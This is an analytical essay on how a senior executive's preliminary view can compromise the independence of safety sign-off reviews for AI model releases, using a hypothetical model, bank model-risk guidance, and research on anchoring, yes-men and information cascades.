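# Independence of safety sign-off reviews from senior leaders' preliminary views on AI releases

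## How a safety sign-off works and where a leader's early view enters

Companies that develop advanced AI models usually test a new model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before they let anyone use it. In the sign-off review, reviewers then judge whether the model is safe enough under the company's own rules. The release decision comes next, when a senior executive decides whether to make the model available to the public, to selected customers or only inside the company. The review gives the executive a second opinion. A preliminary view is a leaning that the executive states or plainly signals before the reviewers have given their verdict. If the reviewers know about that view, it may shift their verdict, and the second opinion then partly repeats the executive's own.

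Suppose a hypothetical company is deciding whether to release a model called Heron. On Monday the testing team posts its results. Heron gave novices more help with a dangerous laboratory procedure than the previous model did, though less than the company's limit allows, and the testers had time for only half of their planned attempts to break its safeguards. The safety staff turn the results into a written assessment and give it to two reviewers who had no part in writing it. On Wednesday the chief executive looks at a summary chart in a product meeting, says that the model "looks fine" and moves on to pricing. One reviewer is in the room, and the other hears about the remark from her manager that afternoon. On Friday both reviewers write that the risk is acceptable. The chief executive reads the two approvals, authorises the release and tells the board that the reviewers agreed.

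Nobody lied or threatened anyone, and the verdict may well be right. But a careful reviewer could have decided either way about the unfinished safeguard tests, and by Friday nobody can find out what these two reviewers would have written if the chief executive had not given an early view.

The testers produced evidence, and the assessment team used it to argue for a conclusion about risk. The two second-line reviewers, meaning reviewers who had neither built the model nor written the assessment, checked that argument. The chief executive weighed their verdict against the company's other goals. The board of directors oversees the chief executive, relying largely on what the chief executive and the reviewers tell it.

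### The three lines model

The term "second-line" comes from the three lines model, which banks and many other large companies use to divide responsibility for risk. The first line is the operating teams, who make the product and manage its risks. The second line is the risk and compliance functions, which advise, monitor and challenge the operating teams. The third line is internal audit, which examines whether the company's risk management works and reports to the board. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) sketches how an AI company could fill these roles. First-line responsibility would start with the research lead or product manager for a particular model and rise to the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. A chief risk officer would report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

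Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it, but he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics he cites say risk staff work too close to the people who earn the profits and come to share their appetite for risk. Risk staff may also fail to notice that they see only what the operating teams choose to show them.

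The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the professional body that publishes the model, wrote in the 2020 version that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. It added that a direct line to the board could give them some independence even from the most senior managers. The IIA's *Statements of Position* have included a replacement for that text since 8 July 2026, with a looser definition of the second line. According to the governance writer Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, it now covers any role that provides "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge", which could include the finance department and much of senior management. An AI company that relied on this definition could count a safety team as second-line even if the team had designed the Heron safeguards it was now judging.

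Heron's reviewers did not design anything, but they ultimately report to the person who said that the model looked fine.

Internal auditors stand outside that line. Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should have them, but warned that senior management can capture an audit team too. Auditors would normally examine the procedure rather than give a verdict on Heron itself. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) listed release gates, escalation routes and controls on overrides among the things auditors could examine. They saw little evidence that independent checks at AI companies yet covered company-wide governance of this kind; outside evaluators mostly tested particular models and safeguards.

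The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety and security chapter appears in *AI Act Documents*, is pushing companies towards a similar division of labour. Signatories assign oversight of the gravest risks to a board committee or another independent body. Executives in charge of research or products are responsible for managing the risks. At least one executive who is not responsible for research or products, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, and an audit function or its equivalent provides assurance to the board. Smaller companies may use simpler arrangements.

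### Effective challenge

An organisation chart shows who may question whom, but not how well they do it. US bank regulators call good questioning "effective challenge", and say banks should subject their models to it. A "model" here is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as how much a trading desk might lose. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, defined effective challenge as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. The people who validate a model should have no stake in whether it passes, know enough to find its faults, and have explicit authority to challenge its developers and raise their findings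 with more senior managers.

The regulators wrote that separate reporting lines could support validators' independence, but that a bank should judge it by "actions and outcomes". As evidence of influence, they suggested a record of cases in which a bank had changed a model, or how it used one, because of the validators' findings.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin of 17 April 2026, rescinded the 2011 guidance, and the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced it the same day. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the principle of effective challenge, under which challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to effect change. The agencies now add that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank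 organises its risk function. They also removed most of the pressure to comply, because supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for ignoring the guidance. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative and agentic AI from its scope, though they plan to ask for information on how banks use both.

So the guidance does not bind an AI company, and it no longer binds even banks very much. It is still a useful standard for a sign-off review, but it has an omission that matters for Heron. In the 2026 text, the agencies consider the challenger's skill, objectivity and standing, but not what the challenger has already heard about the answer management hopes for.

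### Position, information and authority

When a company calls a review independent, it may mean any of three things. The first is independence of position, which depends on who sets the reviewer's pay, promotion and continued employment. The second is independence of information, which depends on what the reviewer knows, when writing the review, about the verdicts other people have reached or favour. The third is authority, the power to block a release or at least to force the question to the board.

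A reviewer can have any of these without the others. Suppose the company also hires an outside evaluator for a fixed fee, and she reads an interview in which the chief executive calls Heron the safest model the company has built. Her position is independent, but her information is not. The opposite is true of a junior employee whose bonus depends on the chief executive but who files his verdict on Tuesday, before the product meeting. A safety committee with a formal veto has full authority, but if the chief executive opens its meeting by saying how well the tests went, its members will still have that opinion in mind when they judge the model.

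Most written rules deal with position and authority. The code of practice in *AI Act Documents* defines an independent external party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. The outside evaluator who read the interview meets that definition. For a company's own staff, the code relies on incentives and "sufficient independence" to encourage an unbiased assessment. It also lists the tone that leaders set as a sign of a healthy risk culture, giving the example of leaders who explain the company's safety framework to staff. Explaining the framework is different from expressing a view on one model. A chief executive can tell reviewers what standard to apply, as in "we delay releases when the tests are incomplete", without telling them the result, as in "Heron looks fine".

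A leader's preliminary view mainly affects a reviewer's independence of information, but her position and authority affect how much harm it does. A reviewer who fears for her job has more reason to agree with the leader's view, and one with no authority may reach an uninfluenced verdict that nobody acts on. Protecting independence of information can be as simple as deciding who speaks first, whereas changing a reviewer's position may take a new reporting line or an outside contract, and granting her a veto means that an executive gives up power.

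Independent reviewers still need information. Signatories of the European code undertake to give their risk staff access to information and knowledge, and a reviewer cannot do her job without the test results. If the chief executive knows that engineers repaired one of Heron's safeguards on Tuesday night, the reviewers need that fact, but not the opinion about release that usually accompanies it. A harder objection is that a reviewer cannot rebut a case for release that she has never seen. She can, however, judge the evidence first and argue with the chief executive afterwards, since it is hard to judge the evidence independently after hearing the chief executive's case.

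### How the view reaches the reviewers

The plainest channel is a direct statement, like the remark in the product meeting. An unfavourable remark, such as "this one worries me", is also a preliminary view, and it may lead reviewers to find more danger in the results than they would have found alone. A chief executive can also convey a view without mentioning safety. If the chief executive asks only about Heron's pricing and launch event, the people in the room can infer that he or she expects to release it.

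A draft assessment can also give reviewers a conclusion before they begin. Reviewers seldom start from raw results, and the first page of the assessment may already rate the risk as acceptable. Sometimes that rating is only the drafters' honest opinion. It carries a preliminary view when the drafters know what the chief executive thinks and have written the assessment to match, or when the chief executive has commented on an earlier version. Either way, the reviewer is now deciding whether to disagree with a finished document instead of deciding how risky Heron is. The drafters also choose which tests to describe at length and which to leave for an appendix, so the critics' complaint about seeing only what the first line shows applies to an AI release as well. For similar reasons, the Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that a model's developer is an important source of information but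 not an objective one, and should never be the only one.

Reviewers can tell from a fixed launch date which verdict the company has planned for, even though the date isn't an opinion about safety. Once the marketing team has booked the event, a reviewer who refuses approval becomes responsible for a delay. Such pressure is probably common, since Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models were then appearing roughly every 110 days. The 2026 bank guidance describes a more honest way to handle a deadline. If an urgent business need forces a bank to use a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies advise it to tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and to consider controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. Applied to Heron, that would mean a restricted release with the review openly marked as unfinished. The company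 could then meet the date by restricting the release, without reviewers having to bend their verdict.

Public promises reach the most reviewers. When a chief executive tells investors or customers that a model will be released in the spring and will be safe, every reviewer can read the statement, including outside evaluators, whom internal rules on meetings would not cover. A public promise is also harder to take back than a remark, so reviewers may reasonably infer that the chief executive is firmly committed.

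A manager may also pass on a leader's remarks, which is how the second of Heron's reviewers learned what the chief executive thought. Qualifications tend to get lost in the retelling, so "Looks fine, if the remaining safeguard tests hold up" can become "she's happy with it". The manager may also write the reviewer's appraisal, in which case the reviewer hears the view from someone with power over her job. Because the conversation happens in a corridor or a private message, an auditor who later reads the file will probably find no record of it.

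### Early views, orders and overrulings

A preliminary view differs from an order. If the chief executive had told the reviewers to approve Heron, they would have known that someone was dictating their verdict, and they could have refused, resigned or gone to the board. After the remark in the product meeting, they had no instruction to refuse, and both could sincerely say that they had reached their own conclusion. Some cases fall in between. "Find me a way to yes" is close to an order, particularly from someone who decides on promotions.

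An open overruling differs because it comes after the reviewers have given their verdict. Suppose the reviewers had written on Friday that the risk was unacceptable because the safeguard tests were incomplete, and the chief executive had released Heron anyway. The decision might have been reckless, or the chief executive might have had good reasons and the authority to act on them. Either way, the file would contain both the reviewers' objection and the decision to proceed, and the board could ask for an explanation.

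A board can also count how often its chief executive overrules safety reviewers. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and OCC similarly told banks to track cases where staff overrode a model's output and to study the reasons, since frequent overrides often meant that the model needed revision. But if the chief executive's preliminary view sways the reviewers, there is no disagreement to count. A company whose reviewers always learn that view first might record no overrulings for years, and its board could easily mistake this for a sign that its releases were sound.

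## Why a leader's view could move a reviewer, and what is lost

Heron's two reviewers could have moved towards the chief executive's view for at least five reasons. They may have started from that view and adjusted too little, or looked mainly for evidence that supported it. They may have reasoned that the chief executive knew something they didn't, or wanted to please the person who decides on their careers. And the second reviewer may have followed the first, who was following the chief executive. The reason matters because protecting reviewers' jobs would deal only with the wish to please.

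### Anchoring

An anchor is a number or verdict that someone sees before making a judgement and that pulls the judgement towards it. The oldest explanation, insufficient adjustment, is that people start at the anchor and move away only until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose a reviewer would find any risk score for Heron from 5 to 7 plausible. She would settle on 5 if she started from a leader's score of 3, and on 7 if she started from a 9.

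On this account, a hurried reviewer should end up closer to the anchor than one who has time to keep adjusting. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested that prediction in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time. In one study, people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints that were far too high or too low, and some had only two minutes for the whole task. The hints did not affect the hurried group's estimates significantly more than the others'. The test was imperfect because the hurried group answered faster but did not report feeling more time pressure. The researchers would still discard the current version of the account, though they expect some other model of adjustment to succeed.

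The main rival explanation is selective accessibility. A reviewer who hears that Heron "looks fine" asks herself whether it does and recalls results that suggest so. Those results then come to mind first when she writes her verdict. In *Anchoring*, Strack, Bahnik and Mussweiler (2016) defended this account by arguing that anchoring closely resembles other effects of information people have recently had in mind. Röseler and colleagues consider the account refuted, and one of the two papers they cite against it is by Bahnik.

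A reviewer who searched selectively would leave a trace in the file, writing at length about the laboratory results that stayed within the limit and only briefly about the unfinished safeguard tests. A reviewer who adjusted too little from the anchor might describe the evidence fairly and still choose too low a score. Under either account, the anchor need not come from anyone important, so a risk rating left over in an old draft could have the same effect as a chief executive's remark. Psychologists have much better evidence that anchors move judgements than for any explanation of why.

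### Learning from a leader who may be right

A reviewer may also have good reason to follow the leader. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper he is reviewing. He cannot judge its quality perfectly, so he should treat the earlier rejection as evidence for rejecting it. The view of Heron's chief executive may likewise be evidence, because the chief executive may have talked to engineers whom the reviewers never met.

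If reviewers are learning in this way, the leader's influence should depend on how much the leader knows. A random number should have no effect, and a chief executive who has only glanced at a summary chart should have little. Suppose the leader's errors are independent of the reviewer's. If their errors are typically the same size, the reviewer will be most accurate if she weights the two readings equally. If the leader's errors are typically twice as large, she should give the leader's reading a weight of only one fifth, and giving it half would make her less accurate than if she had never heard it.

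### Career incentives

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), Prendergast traced conformity to the way firms appraise their staff. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains this with a boss who wants an employee to work hard at estimating some number, such as the best value for a design parameter. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own rougher estimate. The employee then gains by finding out what the boss thinks, which does nothing to improve the boss's estimate. Yes-men can therefore appear even when the boss wants the truth.

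In *Yes-Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins (2007) modelled employees who compete for promotion. They found that employees agree too much with a supervisor when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little information arrives afterwards. AI releases often reveal little about who judged well, because most would probably cause no catastrophe even if the review had been careless. One remedy Nyman and Cummins suggested was to let a committee evaluate employees, so that no single supervisor's opinion counts for so much.

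*Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations* (Rusinowska and Vergopoulos, 2016) derives a formula for how far a worker shifts his stated opinion toward his manager's. In the model, the worker hears the manager's opinion before reporting his own. The manager prefers workers who agree, and exaggerates their performance when reporting it to the firm. The firm uses that report to set the worker's pay, but cuts the manager's wage when the report differs from what the firm itself observed. Misstating his opinion also has a downside for the worker.

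The worker does best by reporting a weighted average of his own opinion and the manager's. The weight on the manager's opinion, w, is k/(k + 1 + c), where c is the cost of his effort and k is the square of the manager's influence on his pay, divided by the penalty for favouritism. If k and c are both 1, w is one third. If the manager's report has no influence on pay, k is zero and the worker says what he thinks. Workers who give the manager's opinion more weight also put in less effort, but this follows from an assumption that flattery and effort each make the other harder.

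Other economists have disputed how general the problem is. Prendergast concluded that a firm might do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, but Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract could in theory secure both effort and honesty. Kim and Ryu argued in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that when only the employee knows how good his information is, he may even defy an instruction in order to look talented.

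The post on Overcoming Bias objects that bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. A boss in Prendergast's position ought to hide his opinion until the last moment, because an employee who already knows it has no reason to work. The post suggests that bosses may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Even a chief executive has investors and customers to impress. Heron's chief executive, who told the board that the reviewers agreed, had some use for their agreement whether or not it was independent.

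### Information cascades

An information cascade begins when someone's best choice is to copy the people before her, regardless of her own information. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes 100 diners choosing in turn between neighbouring restaurants, A and B. General opinion puts the odds at 51 to 49 that A is better. Ninety-nine of the diners have private tips in favour of B, but the one whose tip favours A happens to choose first. The second diner sees that choice, reckons that it cancels out her own tip, and falls back on the general opinion. Her choice of A therefore reveals nothing about her tip, so the third diner is in the same position, as is everyone after her, and all 100 eat at A.

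In Bikhchandani and colleagues' basic model of such queues, each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, sees what everyone earlier chose, and then adopts or rejects. If the first two people both adopt, the third adopts too, even if their own signal is against it. When p is 0.75, a long queue settles on the right choice only about 81% of the time, hardly better than the 75% for one person deciding alone. If people could also see one another's signals, they would almost certainly get it right in the end.

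If the first person to speak is even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone else follows at once and their own private information never comes out. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore saw a case for letting the best-informed people decide last, and for not telling a second doctor what the first one concluded. A company does the opposite when its chief executive speaks first, at least if the staff think the chief executive is the best informed.

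In Banerjee's model, it takes more than two people to cause this kind of loss. The harm falls on those who come later, such as Heron's second reviewer, or a board that hears three people agree and takes this for three separate opinions. The loss also occurs only if people's choices hide part of what they knew. Banerjee contrasts this with a case in which each person states a best estimate of some quantity, and any difference in private evidence shifts that estimate. Later people can then work out what the earlier ones knew, so they lose nothing by looking at the earlier estimates. A verdict of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" hides far more of what a reviewer knows than a score does.

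A cascade is also fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed that one piece of public information, even if weaker than a single person's private signal, can break it however many people have joined. Conformity enforced by punishment is much harder to break. If Heron's reviewers were merely copying, one bad test result on Thursday might have made them think for themselves again, but it might have taken much more than that if they feared for their jobs.

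### Private, anonymous and unpaid verdicts

The career incentive is weaker if the chief executive never sees the individual verdicts, sees them without names, or has no say over the reviewers' pay. Keeping the verdicts from the chief executive is the most reliable of these measures. The economist Andrea Prat modelled experts who worry about their reputations, and found that observing an expert's actions, as opposed to their results, can leave an employer worse off because being watched encourages conformism. Anonymity gives little protection when there are only two reviewers and the chief executive knows how both of them write. If the chief executive has no say over pay, reviewers still want to seem able, and they may have less reason to work hard.

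None of this would prevent anchoring or reasonable learning. An anonymous volunteer can still start from the leader's number, dwell on the evidence that fits it, or conclude that the leader is probably right. Privacy can stop a cascade from spreading if it also hides each verdict from the next reviewer, but the first reviewer may still follow the leader. If people in an anonymous, unpaid experiment move towards a view they have just heard, career incentives can hardly be the reason. To remove all five, a company would have to hide the leader's view and the other reviewers' verdicts from each reviewer until every verdict was on file.

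### Counting the leader's error twice

A small model shows what the company loses. Let T be Heron's true risk on some scale. The leader's reading is L = T + e1 and the reviewer's own reading is R = T + e2. The errors e1 and e2 are independent, average out to zero and have the same variance, s. (Variance is the average squared error, so a smaller one means a more accurate reading.) After hearing the leader, the reviewer reports

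A = (1 − w)R + wL.

At w = 0 she ignores the leader, and at w = 1 she repeats the leader's view. Suppose someone averages the two opinions, believing them to be independent. The average of L and A is T + [(1 + w)e1 + (1 − w)e2]/2, and its error variance is s[(1 + w)² + (1 − w)²]/4 = s(1 + w²)/2. If a second reviewer makes independent errors of the same size and gives the leader the same weight, the average of all three opinions has error variance s(1 + 2w²)/3.

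| Weight on the leader's view (w) | Reviewer's report alone | Average of leader and one reviewer | Average of leader and two reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | 0.5s | 0.33s |
| 0.25 | 0.625s | 0.53s | 0.375s |
| 0.5 | 0.5s | 0.625s | 0.5s |
| 1 | s | s | s |

In the row for w = 0.5, the reviewer's report has half the error variance of her own reading. Listening to the leader has made her more accurate, and a company that scored its reviewers on accuracy would have good reason to praise her. But the error variance of the average of the two opinions rises from 0.5s to 0.625s, because the leader's error now enters it twice, once directly and once through her report. With two such reviewers the variance is 0.5s, the same as with the leader and one independent reviewer, so Heron's second reviewer would in effect have added nothing.

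Small influences do little damage here. At w = 0.25, the leader and one reviewer together are nearly as accurate as they would be if the reviewer hadn't heard the leader's view. The formula depends on the square of w, so a reviewer who exaggerates her disagreement to look clever (a negative w) does as much harm as one who leans equally far towards the leader.

A decision-maker who knows w can recover the reviewer's own reading, R, from the report, A, and the leader's reading, L, using R = (A − wL)/(1 − w). If the leader's reading is 3, the report is 4.5 and w is 0.5, the reviewer's own reading was 6. A decision-maker who guessed that w was 0.25 would calculate 5, and one who took the report at face value would stay at 4.5. If w is 1, the report simply repeats the leader's reading, so the reviewer's own reading can't be recovered.

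In practice, hardly anyone will know w. The manager in Rusinowska and Vergopoulos's model cannot work out the worker's true opinion exactly, because it depends on effort that the manager cannot see. A reviewer who has adjusted too little from an anchor may sincerely believe that her own w is zero. The board is in a worse position, because it may not even know that the chief executive expressed a view.

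### A leader who leans towards release

So far the leader has been as likely to overstate the risk as to understate it. Suppose instead that the chief executive badly wants the launch and underestimates the risk by an average of two points on a ten-point scale, and that s is 1. A reviewer with w = 0.5 then reports a risk that is one point too low on average. Her average squared error is 1.5, with 0.5 from random error and 1 from the chief executive's bias. It would have been 1 if she had heard nothing, so the remark now makes her less accurate too. Adding reviewers who heard the same remark would average out their own random errors but would not reduce the one-point bias.

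Most sign-off reviews end in a yes or a no, so an influence too weak to notice in clear cases can decide close ones. Suppose the company blocks any model that the reviewer scores at 5 or more. Her own score is 6 and the leader's is 3. If she gives the leader's view a weight of w, she reports 6 − 3w, which falls below 5 once w exceeds one third. At w = 0.4 she reports 4.8 and Heron passes. If her own score had been 8, w would have had to exceed three fifths for Heron to pass, but at 5.5 anything over one fifth would have been enough.

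If the company decides by averaging and the leader is unbiased and well informed, two honest opinions of 6 and 3 would also have justified release, because their average is 4.5. But a company that lets a reviewer block a release is asking whether a second person, judging alone, would stop it, and this reviewer would have. With a 6 on file, the chief executive could still have released Heron, but only by openly overruling her. If the file records only "acceptable", even someone who knew w exactly could not recover the 6.

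### What the model leaves out

In the model, w is one fixed number, whatever its cause. A reviewer probably relies on the leader's view more when the evidence is thin. The cause also matters. A reviewer who defers to protect her career still knows what she thinks and might tell an auditor in confidence, while one whose judgement has shifted has no different view to report. The model also takes the reviewer's own reading as given. If the leader's remark made her search less widely or work less hard, R itself would be less accurate, and the loss would be greater than the table shows.

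The most important omission is the errors that the leader and reviewer share. Both may have read the same written assessment and missed the same gaps in it. If their errors have a correlation of r, the error variance of the average becomes s[1 + w² + r(1 − w²)]/2. When the reviewer simply repeats the leader's view, this variance is s. Keeping that view from her reduces it to 0.5s if their errors are independent, to 0.75s if r = 0.5, and only to 0.9s if r = 0.8. If Heron has a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for, both readings will be too low regardless of who speaks first.

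## Experiments on anchoring in people and in language models

So far we have assumed a value for w, the weight on the leader's view. Anchoring experiments are a rough way to measure it. Researchers show two similar groups the same case but different numbers, then compare their answers.

### The wheel of fortune

In the classic anchoring experiment, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. The participants then estimated the percentage. The median was 25% for those who saw a 10 and 45% for those who saw a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

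The anchoring index is the gap between the answers divided by the gap between the anchors. Here the answers differed by 45 − 25 = 20 points and the anchors by 65 − 10 = 55 points, so the index is 20/55, or about 0.36. It would have been 0 if the wheel had made no difference, and 1 if the answers had been as far apart as the anchors.

This index is w in the model from the previous section, where a reviewer reports (1 − w)R + wL. Suppose one group of reviewers hears that a leader's score is 3 and a similar group hears that it is 9. The two groups' own readings should be about the same on average, so their average reports should differ by about 6w, and dividing that difference by 6 gives an estimate of w. In the earlier Heron example, where the reviewer's own score was 6 and the leader's was 3, an index of 0.36 would have been just enough to get Heron released, because the reviewer would have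 reported 4.92, slightly below the blocking score of 5.

However, an anchoring index describes a group. An index of about a third could mean that everyone moved about a third of the way towards the anchor, or that a third of them repeated it and the rest ignored it. A company with two reviewers therefore cannot tell from a published index how either of them would respond to an anchor.

### Estate agents, lawyers and judges

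Northcraft and Neale (1987) tested anchoring in estate agents by asking them to price a house, a task close to their daily work. The agents received a ten-page booklet with the information they needed, and the researchers varied the listing price (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, *Anchoring effect*). According to EdgeProp's *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties*, agents who saw the lowest listing price, $119,900, valued the house at $114,204 on average, while those who saw the highest, $149,900, valued it at $128,754. The anchoring index, which is the difference in valuations divided by the difference in listing prices, was therefore 0.49. A later experiment, in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, produced an index of 0.67 for estate agents.

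But a listing price, unlike a random number, may reflect something the seller knows about the house, so an agent who takes it into account may be learning from it. The estate agents' index probably combines this learning with anchoring.

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, tested whether a prosecutor's demand affects sentencing even when it carries no useful information. Participants read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time, and then chose her sentence. Englich (2006) describes the method in *Blind or Biased?*. In one experiment, practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience saw a demand for three or nine months on probation, which they were told was randomly generated. In another, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give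 a three or a nine. Of these lawyers, 79% said the number was irrelevant to their decision. In both experiments, the higher demand led to longer sentences.

A column on interest.co.nz gives the dice experiment's rounded averages as eight months after a nine and five months after a three. The index is therefore about 0.5, though with rounding it could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.67. The column also calls the dice-throwers judges, a common mistake, since the judges took part in the version with the printed number.

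In another of these studies, trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience decided a rape case in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Mussweiler and colleagues report that judges who heard the student demand 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who heard a demand for 12 months.

| Who judged | Anchors | Gap between anchors | Gap between answers | Index |
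|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants estimating UN membership | 10% and 65% | 55 points | 20 points | 0.36 |
| Estate agents valuing a house | $119,900 and $149,900 | $30,000 | $14,550 | 0.49 |
| Trial judges hearing a student's demand | 12 and 34 months | 22 months | almost 8 months | about 0.35 |
| Junior lawyers throwing dice | 3 and 9 months | 6 months | about 3 months | about 0.5 |

Defence lawyers come closest to the position of a second-line reviewer. In the trials Englich studied, the prosecutor demanded a sentence before the defence recommended one. Although their role is to oppose the prosecution, defence lawyers moved their recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without noticing. Englich suggested that defendants might do better if the defence spoke first.

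American judges have shown similar effects with numbers that they were legally required to disregard. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, review several of their own experiments. In one, judges imagined that they had presided over settlement talks before a trial. Those who learned that the plaintiff would have settled for $175,000 awarded less than judges who heard no figure, and those who learned that the plaintiff wanted at least $10 million awarded more. All of them had read a reminder that they could not use anything said in the talks. In another experiment, administrative law judges set damages for a woman whose employer had racially abused and dismissed her. The median award was $6,250, but it rose to $50,000 among judges who also read that the woman had seen someone win $415,300 in a similar case on a television court show.

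Rachlinski and colleagues admit that the judges might have learned something about the case from most of these numbers. They say the dice experiment avoids that problem, but suspect that participants may not have taken it seriously because it was so odd. The two kinds of experiment have opposite weaknesses, so it is reassuring that their results agree. Whether a reviewer learns from the chief executive's view or is merely anchored by it matters less for a sign-off review than for psychology, because in both cases the reviewer has stopped giving a separate opinion.

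### How well the findings have held up

Anchoring still appeared when other laboratories repeated the experiments, unlike many well-known results in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014), part of the Many Labs project, repeated 13 findings with 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. The four anchoring questions concerned the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Each question produced a statistically significant effect in all 36 samples.

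The researchers measured the effects with Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread of answers within a group. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. The effects here ranged from 1.17 for the question about the distance to New York to 2.42 for the one about babies. The original experiment's figure was 0.93, but it is only loosely comparable because it was an average over 15 questions and the experiment had a different design. The effects were similar in the laboratory and online, and in the United States and elsewhere.

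A large d does not imply a large w. If the anchors are extremely far apart, people who move only a small fraction of the way towards them can still give answers that hardly overlap. The d figures are therefore better evidence that anchoring exists than of how much of a reviewer's verdict would come from her chief executive.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results from the published and unpublished literature. Across the 1,280 results that compared a high anchor with a low one, the average effect was 0.825 on a scale very similar to Cohen's d. The effect stayed large after corrections for extensive publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. For legal decisions, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) found an average d of 0.58 in experiments with a no-anchor control group and 0.91 in those without one.

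The evidence is weakest for incidental anchors, which are numbers that happen to be nearby but that nobody has asked people to consider. Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported that a figure in a phone's model name could shift estimates of how well the phone would sell. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with a much larger sample and found no effect. The blog Replication Index concludes that, because of publication bias, the evidence on such anchors can't be taken at face value. It cites one study of 1,477 car sales that found a small effect (d of about 0.2), but the number in that study had some relation to the bids. A launch date on the ninth of the month is therefore unlikely to raise a reviewer's risk score for Heron.

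Results for prices are mixed too. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of what people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it. Early studies found strong effects, while later ones found weaker and less consistent effects. Random anchors had weaker effects than non-random ones, so the famous demonstrations with wheels and dice may have used the weaker kind. They may therefore understate the influence of a chief executive's opinion of the model under review, which is neither random nor incidental.

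### What makes an anchor stronger

Pooled studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which differences affected anchoring. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* reports a preregistered experiment on 1,968 people that deliberately varied the conditions. Anchors had more effect when they were more extreme and when another task occupied people's minds. They had less effect when they carried less information about the right answer and when people felt they knew more about the subject.

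Most of these conditions would make a leader's verdict a strong anchor. The verdict concerns the exact question the reviewer has to answer, and it comes from someone who may well have relevant information. Reviewers of a new AI model have little experience with anything like it, and they are often busy before a launch. The chief executive's "looks fine" was also fairly extreme for a model with unfinished safeguard tests.

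Röseler (2024) reports three replications with 657 people in which mental load made no difference to anchoring, and urges caution about findings on what strengthens or weakens the effect. Mussweiler and colleagues had earlier concluded that an anchor's extremity did not matter, partly because even the suggestion that Gandhi lived to 140 raised people's estimates of his age. That result shows only that an absurd anchor can still work. Still, it would be rash to build a review procedure on the assumption that an unreasonable opinion from the chief executive will do no harm.

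There is little evidence that the source of an anchor must be credible. The judges who heard a computer science student's demand had no reason to think the student knew about sentencing. In other experiments that Englich describes, sentencing decisions were influenced by a journalist asking whether the sentence would be above or below a certain length, or by a spectator shouting a demand from the public seats. A product manager with no authority over safety might therefore also influence reviewers by giving a verdict on the model.

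An anchor's precision may matter more. According to *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, amateurs move further towards a price the more precise it is, but a very precise price can backfire with experts. If a chief executive put Heron's chance of causing serious harm at 0.37%, that precision might sway the board but backfire with the reviewers. In the metastudy, however, precision had little or no effect.

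The effect doesn't fade quickly either. Mussweiler and colleagues cite an experiment in which it was still apparent a week after people considered the anchor. In the metastudy, putting a page break between the anchor and the question hardly reduced it. Heron's reviewers heard the remark on Wednesday and wrote their verdicts on Friday, and two days was probably not long enough for the effect to wear off.

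### What a single reviewer can do about it

Warning people about anchoring does not seem to reduce it. Wilson and colleagues (1996) told participants that an anchor might distort their answers, and in which direction, but this did not reduce the effect, according to Mussweiler and colleagues. A warning also made no difference in Röseler's replications. Training on bias may be useful for other reasons, but a company should not expect it to prevent reviewers from being influenced by what the chief executive says.

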